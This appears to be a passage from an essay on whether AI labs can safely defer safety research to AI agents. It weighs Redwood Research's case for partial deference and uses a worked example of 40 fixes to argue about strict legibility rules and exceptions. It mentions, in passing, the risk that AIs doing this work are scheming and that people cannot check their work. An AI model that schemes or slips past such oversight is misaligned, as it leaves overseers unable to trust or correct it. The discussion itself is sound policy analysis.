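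Bowkis and colleagues assume that mistakes will not come to light safely before a dangerous system is in use. That seems right for the most capable models, but experiments on weaker ones can reveal some mistakes in time. The strongest reply is that people who cannot recognise a sound safety argument from an agent may not recognise one from a colleague either, in which case refusing to delegate does not solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that an agent's errors are likely to be harder to spot.

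*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that *deference*, letting AIs do nearly all the work and make the strategic decisions, is probably the best option for a developer that is in a great hurry and cannot get more time. But it warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that having more time would be much better. It recommends using AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because less capable ones are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming.

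The essay gives perhaps a more than 90% chance that the first such AIs will manage the risks if people make them aligned, wise and competent enough, even with a lead of only a month or so over other dangers. That estimate is a guess, and most of the difficulty is in making the AIs that good. The essay mostly assumes that people have already dealt with scheming, and it concedes that nobody can effectively check whether AIs are doing this work well.

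Its most practical suggestion is that deference to agents can be partial. A laboratory could rely on agents to find bugs but not to choose its research strategy, and extend their authority one task at a time. This fits the evidence better than a single decision about whether to trust AI. The current evidence supports at most limited use of the agent's 300-page argument, because nobody has shown that agents judge such questions better than people do.

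### When a strict rule reduces safety

The safest rule for a single result may not be the safest for a whole laboratory. Suppose agents propose fixes for 40 known failures in the next model, and four of the fixes do not work. A strict rule would require people to understand each fix before accepting it. This would cut the share of accepted fixes that do not work from 10% to 5%, but people could review only 20 of the 40 fixes before the planned release date.

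| | Failures left if the company releases on schedule | Failures left if it waits for all 40 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the strict rule | 4 | 4 |
| With the strict rule | 21 | 2 |

The strict rule halves the number of failures left if the release is delayed, but otherwise it leaves 21 instead of four. The company would at least know about 20 of the 21 and could keep the model away from tasks where they matter. It has no such protection against a failure it wrongly believes it has fixed. But in many cases, 21 failures would still be worse than four.

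A requirement on safety research should also apply to the model's release. If the company can ship the model while fixes wait for review, the rule slows only the safety team. The same happens on a larger scale if a laboratory holds safety research to a strict standard but sets none for research on more capable models. Carlsmith considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even if agents can do safety research well, because trying to do all of that research during very rapid progress would be dangerous.

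Bodkin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by applying their audits to all of a company's research. An equal rule may still burden safety work more, because arguing that a model is honest takes much more explanation than showing that one is faster. The laboratory should track how long each kind of work waits for approval, and if safety work waits longer, give it more reviewers or slow the other work.

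Asimov Press argues against slowing down at all and for building better ways to explain what AI discovers. This advice is reasonable for a new material or drug that people can test before they depend on it, but much weaker for a release that nobody can safely test in advance, because having time to understand the evidence is part of the protection.

Even a well-designed legibility rule needs exceptions. If an agent finds a way to stop an attack under way, the laboratory should use it immediately and work out afterwards why it succeeded. Someone should sign for each exception, state what would justify ending it, and set a date on which it expires unless people understand the result by then. The laboratory should also publish how many exceptions it grants, because if it exempts half of its important safety results, it no longer has a legibility requirement in practice.
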